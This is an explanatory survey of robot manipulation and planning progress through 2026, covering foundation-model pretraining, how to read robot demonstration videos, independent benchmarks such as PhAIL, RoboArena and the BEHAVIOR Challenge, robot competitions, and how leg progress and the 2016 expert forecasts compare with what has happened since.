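Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also uses Holson's household challenges to test whether pretraining on other robot tasks helps. It compares a model based on π0.6, which had this pretraining, with an ordinary vision-language model, which did not. The company fine-tuned both on demonstrations of the challenges, with less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The π0.6 model succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and completed 72 percent of the work on average. The other model never succeeded and completed 9 percent on average.

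This gap is much wider than the one Toyota found, probably because the baseline was weaker. Toyota's baselines were single-task policies designed for robot control, and they often did well. The baseline here was an ordinary vision-language model, which had to learn everything about movement from a few hours of recordings. The result is good evidence that a VLA needs robot pretraining, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-made single-task policy.

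According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), the robot learned to turn a sock inside out from 176 demonstrations, which took about eight hours to record. The newsletter also reports that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. It counts ten completed tasks instead of eleven because the robot peeled an orange with a tool, which broke Holson's rules. One of the tasks the robot failed was hanging up an inside-out dress shirt. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem that more training could not have fixed.

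In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of tasks that includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. About seven months later, Understanding AI had found no one who claimed to have solved any of these tasks.

### Larger models and larger claims

The Toyota team also varied the amount of pretraining data, using a quarter, half or all of its own tasks, or all of them plus the public data. Each increase clearly improved performance on new simulated tasks with few demonstrations. Companies are now pretraining on much more data in the hope that this trend continues.

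Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video recorded by people. The company says the model demonstrates the first true scaling law in robotics based entirely on human data. A scaling law is a predictable gain in performance from more training data. Toyota had published a similar trend a year earlier, but it used robot demonstrations. If other laboratories reproduce Dyna's result, it will count against Brooks's prediction that video of people can't produce dexterity, at least for the tasks Dyna chose.

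Generalist AI, the maker of GEN-1, has focused on getting robots to learn new tasks quickly. In March 2026 it showed a robot putting a phone into its box and taking it out again at a trade fair. Understanding AI reports that roboticists were impressed by the company's claim that it had prepared the demonstration in a few days without training the robot in the exhibition hall, because a change of lighting was once enough to make such a demonstration fail. In August Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after a person had shown it how once, and a competitor, Skild AI, soon made a similar claim.

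Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, considers the problem of new backgrounds basically "solved", at least for his company. He is less sure about new objects. He gives the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles.

Physical Intelligence has published some results from paid work. In February 2026 its π0.6 model ran a robot at a commercial laundry and worked autonomously 92 percent of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a person controlled the robot the rest of the time, that was about five minutes of every hour. In a warehouse, the model packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

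Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that almost nobody has independently tested the leading American models, including DYNA-2, Skild's S1 and Generalist's GEN-1.5. Access may become easier, because Generalist and Physical Intelligence both opened waiting lists on 13 October 2026 for developers who want to use their best models, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*.

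### How to read a robot video

Until independent tests exist, most of the evidence is video, and the first thing to establish is who controls the robot. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a party in October 2024, but people were almost certainly operating them remotely, according to Understanding AI. Even a robot that acts autonomously on camera may have needed a person to step in between scenes.

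Some videos of robots are also sped up. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) labels one of its videos as running at double speed. Rivière and Denain found videos of robots tidying bedrooms at up to ten times real speed. They also found a video of a robot putting earphones into their case, but its playback speed varied, so nobody could time the task properly.

A long, uncut video is much better evidence of a robot's skill than a short clip. In June 2025 the humanoid maker Figure published an uncut, hour-long video of a robot sorting packages. The robot took 4.05 seconds per package on average and turned the barcode the right way about 95 percent of the time, according to Postimees' *Vaata, millise osavuse ja kiirusega see robot pakke sorteerib*. At those rates it handles about 890 packages an hour and turns about 44 of them the wrong way. A one-minute clip would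 show about 15 packages, and 46 percent of such clips would contain no mistakes.

Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot was four times slower than an average worker. Based on the hour of footage, the worker would have to handle a package every second for that to be true, so the real difference is probably smaller.

People may also have done the hard part before filming started. When a Berkeley robot assembles a shelf, it positions the planks, but a person puts in the screws, and one plank has handles made for the robot. In videos of Zippy, a pair of robot arms that cooks meat, people have already peeled and cut the ingredients.

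Finally, the robot may have practised with the same object shown in the video. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that lock. Galbot's robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse needs training for every new item, although Galbot says this takes only five minutes. Physical Intelligence's test of π0.6 is far better evidence of generalisation, because the robot worked in an unfamiliar home and folded 50 items that were new to it.

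### Independent tests

Published success rates often rest on very few attempts. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers with typical methods and found that most tested each policy 10 to 20 times per condition and none stated a margin of error. If a robot folds 16 of 20 shirts correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two policies, a tester who only counts successes needs at least 600 attempts with each object.

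His own benchmark, PhAIL, also measures how long each attempt takes, which provides more information per attempt. Four publicly available policies had to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another with the same arm. People then did the same job by teleoperating that arm. The best policy took about seven times as long per item as the people did, even though the benchmark caps the time it counts for a failure. Both used the same motors and two-finger gripper, so the difference must come from the policy. However, Arkhangelskiy used each policy's standard training recipe, and none of the four was among the companies' newest models.

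*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) divided the work of testing robot policies among seven universities, where volunteers ran two policies on the same task and judged which did better. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies that was more accurate than one from a conventional central test. But a ranking doesn't show how often a policy succeeds, so even the top policy could fail most of the time.

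The method also relies on honest volunteers. Some teams that later signed up to compare policies often did not finish their assigned comparisons, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. A team could abandon comparisons that were going badly for its own model.

In 2026, researchers also began to test whether general-purpose AI models can control robots. GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. According to Understanding Robots, it did very well on tasks where the instructions were the hard part, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that required precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models had the opposite strengths, so the ranking depended largely on which tasks the benchmark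 included.

A November benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, showed the same division more sharply. Nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid while a separate program kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. When they managed to lift a box, they pressed it between the robot's palms instead of closing the fingers around it.

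AI models control robots considerably better when they have better software tools. Robocurve, an independent tester, had GPT-6 Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The model succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With improved control software, the same model succeeded every time and typically took four minutes.

Anthropic found that language models handle objects far better when they supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA) than when they control the robot arm directly. But the pair did worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks the VLA could not do by itself. Progress in reasoning has therefore helped robots decide what to do with an object more than it has helped them grasp it.

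### What already works

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 robot tasks. All three tasks that involve moving around, such as delivering food, were in commercial or pilot use, but only one of the eleven that involve handling objects was.

| Task | Stage | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use | Close to human |
| Sorting packages | Works in the laboratory | Up to 4 times slower |
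| Folding basic laundry | Works in the laboratory | 5 times slower for towels, 20 times for an inside-out T-shirt |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the laboratory | Slow |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Partly works in the laboratory | 3 to 5 times slower |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Partly works in the laboratory | 27 seconds per plug, on easily reached ports |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Partly works in the laboratory | 40 percent slower for the fastest dishwasher loading |
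| Watering plants | Partly works in the laboratory | Up to 2 times slower |
| Taking out the trash | Partly works in the laboratory | About 10 times slower |
| Cooking simple meals | Barely begun | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Barely begun | No full attempt yet |

The warehouse robot is Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that moves items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage into compartments. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Amazon makes the job easier by keeping people out of the robot's area and designing the shelves for it, and the arm signals for help when it can't handle an item.

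Laundry is one of the tasks robots do best with their hands. Physical Intelligence reports 95 percent success with T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent with harder items such as jeans, though someone has to button a shirt before the robot starts. Dyna's robots do simpler work on a larger scale. In three months they folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and 99 percent passed the quality check.

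In an earlier test, a Dyna robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at 60 percent of human speed. That is about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person would take about a minute. A minute is long for a simple fold, so either the fold was elaborate or the comparison left out some of the robot's time.

Rivière and Denain point out that low speed is often tolerable. A robot that is three times slower than a person but works 20 hours a day does almost as much as a person does in seven hours. A robot that is ten times slower does only two hours' worth, which may be enough for household chores that aren't urgent, such as laundry. But homes are harder for robots than factories because a household robot has to cope when the family buys new pots or moves the furniture, while a factory can keep its shelves and parts the same for years.

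The gap between what videos show robots doing and what the whole job requires is widest for cooking. By February 2026, robots had made a peanut butter sandwich, an omelette and fried shrimp, each after training for that dish, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. Slow or clumsy work also matters more in cooking than in laundry, because a robot can refold a towel but can't fix an overcooked egg.

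## Can robots plan and finish long physical tasks?

To clear a dinner table, a robot has to use many skills in a row and move between them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, measured how much less reliable this makes a robot. They trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on single kitchen skills in RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark, and it succeeded in 80 percent of attempts. They then used a planning program to combine such skills into 20 household tasks of 2 to 15 steps, in which the robot also had to drive between parts of the room. The robot completed only 19 of 100 runs.

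Compounding errors account for most of the drop. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time and the tasks range evenly from 2 to 15 steps, a robot that never retries a failed step should finish about 22 percent of them. But this robot could retry steps, so its skills probably worked less well in sequence than alone. Each skill starts with the robot and the objects wherever the last skill left them, and the VLA's training may not have included those positions.

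### When a correct plan fails

A robot may choose the right next step, such as putting a plate in the dishwasher, and still be unable to do it. It may be standing where its arm can't reach the rack, or it may have a dish in each hand and be unable to pull the rack out.

Objects also turn up in unexpected places. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to take bacon out of a fridge and cook it. In seven of ten tests, the bacon tray was on a shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in all 199 training demonstrations. The robot achieved none of the task's goals in any test, although the team's robot from the previous year had achieved about three quarters of them. The lower shelf can't be the whole explanation, because the robot also failed when the tray was in its usual place.

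A robot must also notice its own mistakes. If its gripper misses a plate and it doesn't detect this, it will continue to the dishwasher without the plate. A camera image of a plate between the fingers doesn't prove that the grip is secure. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University recommends also checking whether the object moves with the hand.

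### Searching over steps and motions together

Suppose a plate and a frying pan are on the table, and the dishwasher's lower rack has three free slots, numbered 3, 5 and 6. The plate fits in any of them, but the pan needs two neighbouring slots. The robot's arm reaches 80 centimetres, and the open door keeps the robot 60 centimetres from the machine. The robot can't reach a slot 40 centimetres inside until it slides the rack out over the door.

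The older method, combined task and motion planning, settles all of this before the robot moves. One program searches for a sequence of steps using preconditions and effects, as in the block problems. Another checks whether the robot can physically carry out each step. For each placement, it tries different grips and standing positions, calculates the joint angles that would put the hand there, and looks for a path on which the arm hits nothing. If it finds none, the search has to change the plan:

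| Proposed steps | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plate in slot 5, then the pan in the rack | The pan has no two neighbouring slots left | Put the plate in slot 3 |
| Put the plate in slot 3 | The slot is 100 cm away | Slide out the rack first |
| Pick up both dishes, then slide out the rack | No hand is free | Slide out the rack before picking anything up |

The finished plan is to slide out the rack, put the pan in slots 5 and 6, put the plate in slot 3 and slide the rack back in.

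Checking every combination would take too long. With 10 grips, 10 standing positions and 5 angles for the dish, there are 500 ways to make one placement and 125 million ways to make three. Planners therefore often choose a promising sequence of steps first and work out the motions only for that sequence.

Passing these checks guarantees only that a plan works in the program's model of the kitchen. Engineers have to supply the shape and position of each object and the effects of each action, which is manageable for a pan but very hard for a wet cloth. If the rack rolls back in while the robot is fetching the pan, the robot has to measure the scene again and make a new plan.

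### A language model picks the next step

Many current systems choose one step at a time. A model trained on text and images receives the instruction, the latest camera images and a record of what the robot has done. It outputs a short command such as "pick up the pan", and a VLA carries it out. The model then receives new images and either repeats the step or moves on to the next one.

The model in such a system has learned from text that pans go in the lower rack, so nobody has to specify this. But nothing in the loop ensures that the arm can reach slot 3 or that the plate leaves room for the pan.

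Wang and colleagues restored some of the older checks. Before the robot handles an object, their program uses a depth camera to estimate the object's distance. If the object is out of range, the program finds the robot a better place to stand and a route to it. This check is cruder than full motion planning because it ignores joint limits and collisions between the arm and its surroundings. The team also gave the planner summaries of demonstration videos and a searchable memory of earlier camera images, so it could look up where a basket had last been. Another program corrected the hand's position just before it grasped or released something.

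With these additions, the VLA completed 47 percent of the runs instead of 19 percent. On two tasks with a physical robot, successes rose from 5 to 13 out of 20. The VLA had not changed, so much of its apparent lack of skill was a lack of information about where to stand and what had already happened.

### Spot reads the gauges

In April 2026 Boston Dynamics gave Spot a model of this kind, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The model interprets images, plans tasks and judges whether a step has succeeded, and it can call a VLA or other software to act. Spot uses it to look for spills and dangerous debris and to read instruments, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics' Robot Dog Can Now Read Gauges, Spot Spills, and Reason*.

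*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model succeeded 86 percent of the time at reading instruments such as pressure gauges, up from 23 percent for the previous version. Its success rate rose to 93 percent when it could also zoom in on the image and write code to calculate where the needle stood between two marks.

Google DeepMind reported these results from its own benchmark and didn't specify in the announcement how close a reading has to be to count as correct. At 93 percent, a robot that photographed 100 gauges would misread about seven, which may be too many if nobody checks the readings. Inspection is also easier to plan because mistakes are easier to recover from. Taking a photograph changes nothing in the plant, so Spot can retake a blurred one, whereas dropping a plate changes the task a robot has to plan for.

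### A hundred household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a contest in which a robot does tasks in simulated homes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) lists 100 tasks, twice as many as the year before, and 20,000 teleoperated demonstrations for training. The robot has wheels and two arms with simple grippers. Its time limit is one and a half times the length of the average demonstration, or about nine minutes for a typical task.

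The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) ranks entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves, averaged over all attempts and tasks. A robot that puts four of five plates in the dishwasher scores 0.8, but this doesn't count as full success. The organisers re-run only the top few entries on hidden versions of the tasks. The other teams' scores come from their own tests on public versions.

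The table gives the 2025 winner's results from BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) and three results from 2026. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second. Larchenko and colleagues came ninth.

| System | Tested on | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner (50 tasks) | Hidden versions | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| Second place, 2026 | Hidden versions | 0.615 | 41.2% |
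| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2026 | Public versions | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| Ninth place, 2026 | Public versions | 0.446 | 27.3% |

The new tasks explain little of the improvement. Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy scored 0.371 on the 50 old tasks and 0.392 on all 100, so the new tasks were only slightly easier for it. The time limit had also become stricter. Failed runs got further too. The second-placed system scored 0.615 with 41.2 percent full success, so its failed runs must have achieved about 35 percent of their goals on average, compared with about 16 percent for the 2025 winner.

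These scores are weaker evidence of planning ability than the length of the tasks suggests. Every task came with 200 demonstrations, so a policy could learn the order of the steps by imitation. The second-placed system switches between versions of its policy that specialise in picking, placing, opening or closing, without a general-purpose language model in charge. It switches according to a separate network's estimate of how far the task has progressed, because similar camera images can call for different actions at different stages.

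### Choosing steps or carrying them out

Wang and colleagues reviewed the 81 runs in which their original system failed and attributed each failure to the earliest error that the robot never recovered from. They had recordings, the planner's history and the simulator's data on where each object was.

| Cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong step or target | 17 | 21% |
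| Navigation, or stopping in an unsuitable place | 21 | 26% |
| Grasping, placing or other handling | 43 | 53% |

The planning errors mostly came from losing track of what the robot had already done. The labels look fairly dependable, since three reviewers agreed on 26 of the 30 runs they checked. It's less clear whether the middle row, which covers bad choices of where to stand, should count as planning errors. Combined task and motion planning treats that choice as part of the plan, and by that definition planning errors caused nearly half of the failures. If planning only means choosing steps, they caused about a fifth.

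Each failed run also has only one recorded cause, so the shares don't show how many runs would have succeeded with better hands. A robot that had grasped the plate might have failed at the next step for a different reason.

Larchenko and colleagues compared failures on the same ten tasks in 2025 and 2026 and found that the same imbalance had grown. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 runs to 6.7, while failures of dexterity rose slightly, from 29.8 to 32.2. The counts include fractions because they divided a run with several causes of failure between those causes. The robot got through more of the early steps and therefore reached more of the difficult grasps, so the rise in dexterity failures doesn't necessarily mean it had become clumsier.

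Planning failures and execution failures can be hard to separate. In a book-packing task, the system correctly identified the current stage, but its policy sometimes made the robot reach for the books before putting the box in place. A program that records only the chosen step would score this as a good plan.

Larchenko and colleagues also tried putting GPT-6 Astra in charge. In one version, the learned policy controlled the robot, and GPT-6 Astra took over briefly when the robot got stuck. The team could not attribute any gain to these interventions. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, the robot scored zero in all eight attempts, because control always returned to the learned policy, which couldn't make the precise movement.

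In the other version, GPT-6 Astra controlled the whole task. It first practised on training versions of the task and wrote itself instructions. It then measured positions from depth images and used a control program to move the hand to them. On 14 tasks its average score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The team had picked tasks on which the policy was weak, so the gap would be smaller across all 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra also took about 17 times as long as the robot's movements did, and the simulation paused while it computed, whereas a pan of milk on a real stove would keep heating. Its remaining failures were mainly in precise movements such as pouring, though it sometimes got stuck in a loop when a task looked finished but wasn't.

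The Shanghai team tested retries on a physical robot making pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes. They studied two steps at which the robot often fumbled the filter. When it retried with the same policy, it recovered in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. The team then added a small network that adjusts the movement according to what happened in the failed attempt, and the robot recovered in 94 and 82 trials. The decision to retry was the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from how the robot moved.

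### Contests in real buildings

At the World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026, robots faced some of these problems outside simulation. According to China Daily's *Robots rapidly adapt to real-world tasks* (2026), 21 of the 51 events imitated real jobs, with changing light and unexpected changes of task.

The firefighting contest was held at a real fire station in Beijing. Each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, find and close three open valves of different types, and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Global Times (2026) reports that three of the twelve teams that competed on 16 August finished. Rain and changing light made objects harder for the robots to recognise. The Tiangong team's robot completed only one of the three tasks, and the team's representative named failed object recognition and a wrong choice of path as questions to investigate.

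The company UniX AI, one of the finishers, had planned for failed attempts. Its robot could try the extinguisher up to three times and would stop as soon as it detected white smoke. It needed two attempts to line up its hand. This is a simple form of the retry loop that current planners use, except that engineers had chosen the test for success in advance.

At a Beijing hotel, robots had 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock towels, slippers and water, remove dirty linen and make the bed. In a working library, they had 30 minutes to collect returned books, shelve them and correct misplaced ones. The household contest, with 38 teams, offered 75 points for tidying a living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for washing and hanging laundry (Global Times, 2026). During the chores, a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then carry on. This tests whether a robot remembers what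 it has already done, something Wang and colleagues' planner often failed to do.

The hotel and household contests halved the score of any teleoperated run, and in the household contest a single human intervention made the whole run count as teleoperated. A flawless teleoperated run therefore earned 150 points instead of 300, and an autonomous robot could beat it by completing just over half the chores.

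Galbot's robot won the household contest without human control, and it also won the catering and retail contests, according to Global Times (2026). The newspaper gives no scores, so the medals show that the robot beat its rivals but not how much of the laundry it hung up.

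## How much does progress in legs say about when the other gaps will close?

The best humanoid took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025, and a year later one beat the human world record. It is tempting to conclude that robots able to cook and clean can't be far behind. The argument has three premises:

- Engineers long found it very hard to make machines walk and run.
- Legs then improved within a few years.
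- The same methods, with much more money, are now going into hands.

If all of this is true, hands should also improve within a few years. A bolder conclusion is that reasoning and planning should too. But Karol Hausman, a founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics".

### Forty years or seven

Walking was hard to achieve. Moravec placed locomotion beside hand-eye coordination among the last human skills that machines would match. Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo worked on two-legged walking mechanisms in the mid-1960s, and Honda started in the late 1980s but did not unveil its humanoid ASIMO until 2000, as Brooks recounts.

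Whether legged robots improved quickly depends on the starting year. The record sprint came 42 years after Raibert's one-legged hopping machine of 1984, but only seven years after the simulation-trained ANYmal of 2019. Progress in those seven years was fast partly because engineers had spent the earlier decades working out the physics of balance and building motors that yield on impact.

To predict how robot hands will progress, we therefore need to know which stage they have reached. Work on them started early. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks, about a decade before Waseda finished its first complete humanoid. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley folded towels it had not seen before, taking roughly 25 minutes per towel. The Dyna robot that folded napkins for 24 hours took about 100 seconds per napkin. That is about fifteen times faster,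 fifteen years later, although napkins are easier to fold than towels.

Robot hands are like the legs of 2019 in that trained policies now do things that hand-written programs never managed. Their hardware is closer to that of legs in the 1980s, because nobody has yet built jointed fingers that survive years of factory work. The seven-year count is too optimistic if such fingers are necessary, but it may be about right if simple grippers are enough for most jobs, as the results on Holson's challenges suggest.

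### What legs and hands share

Some of the progress in legs directly helps manipulation. The motors that let a leg yield when it hits the ground also suit shoulders and elbows, because an arm that yields does less damage when it bumps into a shelf. They don't help beyond the wrist, because a finger has no room for such a motor.

Robot bodies have also become much cheaper. Unitree offered its G1 humanoid from $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller model from about $5,900 in 2025, while research humanoids of the previous decade often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. More laboratories can now afford robots and use them to collect data.

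Cheap robot bodies also have limits. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Understanding AI, said that Unitree's G1 could once carry a box of a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most before it overheated and had to rest for 30 minutes or more. Unitree has since improved the design, and the robot can now work for five to 15 minutes for every ten minutes of rest. That means it can work about 33 to 60 percent of the time, which is acceptable for experiments but not for a factory shift.

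The closest link between legs and hands is whole-body control, in which one controller moves all the joints together. A person who lifts a heavy box from the floor steps closer, crouches and leans back, so the legs do much of the work. In August 2025 Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute showed Atlas using whole-body control with a single trained policy, a network with about 450 million parameters that set targets for the hands, torso and feet together. Atlas took spare legs for Spot from a cart, folded them and put them on a shelf, then cleared other parts out of a bin, stepping and crouching when it needed to reach further. It kept working when a person shut the lid of a box and pushed the box across the floor during the demonstration.

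A video can't show how often such a robot fails, but it does show that walking and handling no longer need separate programs. Atlas's legs brought its hands to the right place and gave them a firm base, but it still had to learn handling from operators who controlled it in virtual reality.

### The leg recipe on a hand

Engineers have also tried reinforcement learning in simulation, the method that worked for legs, on hands. In 2018, OpenAI used it to train Dactyl, a system that controlled a Shadow Dexterous Hand. Dactyl had to use the robot's fingers to turn a block on its palm to one target orientation after another. The simulation varied the friction, the block's size and weight, and the behaviour of the motors, much as Hwangbo and colleagues varied the body of ANYmal.

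The method worked, but Dactyl did worse on the physical hand than in simulation. In simulation, it typically reached 50 targets in a row, the most the test allowed. On the physical hand, with sensors tracking the block's position, the median was 13, compared with zero for a policy trained without the variations.

In 2019 OpenAI used a similar policy to solve a Rubik's Cube with one hand. An ordinary solving program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to turn them. It succeeded 60 percent of the time on scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20 percent on the hardest, which needed 26.

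ANYmal is a useful comparison because its engineers published their results in the same year:

| Skill | Simulated practice | Relative to ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal walking | 9 days | 1 |
| Dactyl turning a block | about 100 years | 4,000 |
| Dactyl turning a Rubik's cube | about 13,000 years | 500,000 |

The ratios exaggerate the difference in difficulty, because ANYmal's engineers measured its motors carefully while OpenAI relied more on varying the simulation. Even so, the gap is very large for tasks in which the object never leaves the hand. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021 because, according to Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, progress was faster in fields with plenty of data.

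This method has improved since then. In 2022 a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA did a task like Dactyl's with a cheaper four-fingered hand and far less computing equipment. In 2025 a humanoid learned in simulation, without demonstrations, to pass objects from one hand to the other. But in the box-opening experiments of 2026, policies that scored almost perfectly in simulation still performed differently on the robot. Eight years after Dactyl, robots can learn selected hand tasks in simulation, but it has not become the standard training method for hands as it has for walking.

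Work on robot hands therefore uses only partly the same methods as work on legs. Investors are funding it, and Skild AI alone has raised $1.4 billion, according to The Robot Report. But most of the robots that fold laundry or pack boxes learned from human demonstrations. Walking policies mostly don't use demonstrations, so success with legs is weak evidence for that method.

### Dancing and useful work

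In February 2026, Unitree's humanoids performed martial arts, spins and backflips at China's televised Spring Festival Gala. A year earlier, they had walked stiffly across the same stage waving handkerchiefs. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that such performances reveal little about a robot's ability to do useful work. Brian Machado, who runs the robot maker Bracket Bot, told the newsletter that this is because in a dance "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot picks them up, and the robot has to predict those responses.

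Legs also have an economic advantage over hands, in addition to the advantages in contact, data and reward already described. Walking is a single skill that is useful in almost any building, so a company can spend years perfecting it and sell the result widely. A policy for folding towels has a smaller market because it is useful only where there are towels to fold. Understanding AI points out that conventional machines usually already do the individual tasks that justify expensive engineering. A robot hand has to generalise before it can compete for the rest. The roboticist Chris Paxton observes that a large share of today's humanoid deployments involve just four jobs: moving rigid objects, turning packages round, packing boxes and folding clothes.

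Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, goes further and estimates that manipulation accounts for more than 90 percent of the value in robotics. He sells robot models, so he has a reason to emphasize manipulation, but the figure is plausible for factories and homes, where paid work rarely consists only of walking.

The dances are still good evidence about robots' bodies, though poor evidence about their hands. A robot that lands a backflip has strong motors, quick sensors and a controller that tolerates errors, all of which it also needs to carry a heavy box down a flight of stairs. The newsletter itself says the dances reflect massive progress in hardware and training.

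A rough calculation with Bayes' rule shows how far leg progress should change someone's mind. Suppose a person gives a 30 percent chance that robots will match people at household handling within ten years. If that is going to happen, fast progress in legs by 2026 was very likely, say 90 percent. If it isn't, legs might well have improved anyway, because they don't need touch or soft objects, so say 60 percent. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

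(3 to 7) × 0.9/0.6 = 4.5 to 7, or about 39 percent

The inputs are guesses, but only their ratio matters. If legs had an 80 percent chance of improving even if hands stayed clumsy, the estimate rises only to 33 percent. Direct evidence about hands deserves more weight. By Understanding AI's count, Physical Intelligence completed ten of Holson's fifteen challenges within three and a half months, much sooner than Holson had expected. That would have been surprising if robot hands were not improving.

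### Do legs bear on reasoning and planning?

Progress in legged robots has almost no direct bearing on reasoning or planning, since a walking policy follows commands and doesn't plan. The advances in mathematics came from systems without bodies.

But the two advances have a common cause. Both relied on reinforcement learning with a computer that could easily grade every attempt, by checking whether the simulated robot had fallen or whether the answer was correct. On this view, progress in legs is another example of Narayanan's pattern, in which AI improves fastest where each attempt can be graded quickly and accurately. It suggests that a gap can close quickly once somebody builds a way to practice with this kind of grading, but it doesn't show when anyone will build one for washing dishes or choosing research questions.

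Robots may get their longer-term planning from general-purpose AI companies. Gervet told Understanding AI that he expects those companies to solve it, and that companies like his should build skills that last five to ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra's results in the simulated household tasks give this some support. The newsletter objects that planning may be hard to separate from these shorter skills, because people often learn something during a small step that changes their whole plan, as when a cook finds that the milk has gone off and has to rethink dinner. Memory is another obstacle. A robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, far too much for a model to keep, and Physical Intelligence's most recent model can retain up to 15 minutes of observations by condensing them into text.

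### What researchers expected in 2016

Past forecasts test how well people can predict the order in which AI gains these skills. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when 32 milestones would become feasible. Four of those milestones match the skills discussed here.

Each question went to a random group of respondents. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success, and others gave the chance of success after 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the number of years at which the averaged curve reached 50 percent. The dates below add that number to mid-2016.

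| Milestone | Respondents | Median forecast | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 30 | 5.6 years (start of 2022) | Not reached |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 35 | 8.4 years (autumn 2024) | Not reached |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 28 | 11.8 years (spring 2028) | Reached in effect, April 2026 |
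| Match the best contestants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 33.8 years (spring 2050) | Reached by November 2025 |

The respondents expected laundry first, then LEGO, the race and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Instead, the Putnam came first and the race second, and laundry and LEGO are still to come.

The evidence for these outcomes varies in quality. The 5-kilometre result can be inferred from the Beijing half-marathon, which is more than four times as long. The autonomous winner averaged about 2 minutes 23 seconds per kilometre, fast enough to run 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, compared with a human road record of 12:49. For the Putnam, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best human scored 90. Those problems had been public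 for almost a year, but AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so there is little doubt that AI has reached this milestone.

Laundry is the clearest miss. Robots now fold well enough for commercial customers, but the milestone also requires them to work as fast as a shop employee, and they were still far slower when Epoch AI graded it in February 2026. Several companies have made laundry their showpiece, so they haven't neglected the problem. The background to the LEGO question included a 2016 robot that could join single large bricks. Nobody appears to have claimed success with arbitrary sets since.

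The errors also differ in size. The race came about two years earlier than forecast and the Putnam about 24 years earlier, while laundry is almost five years late and LEGO two. These researchers forecast progress in legs very well, but they badly misjudged mathematics, which advanced faster than they expected, and hands, which have advanced more slowly.

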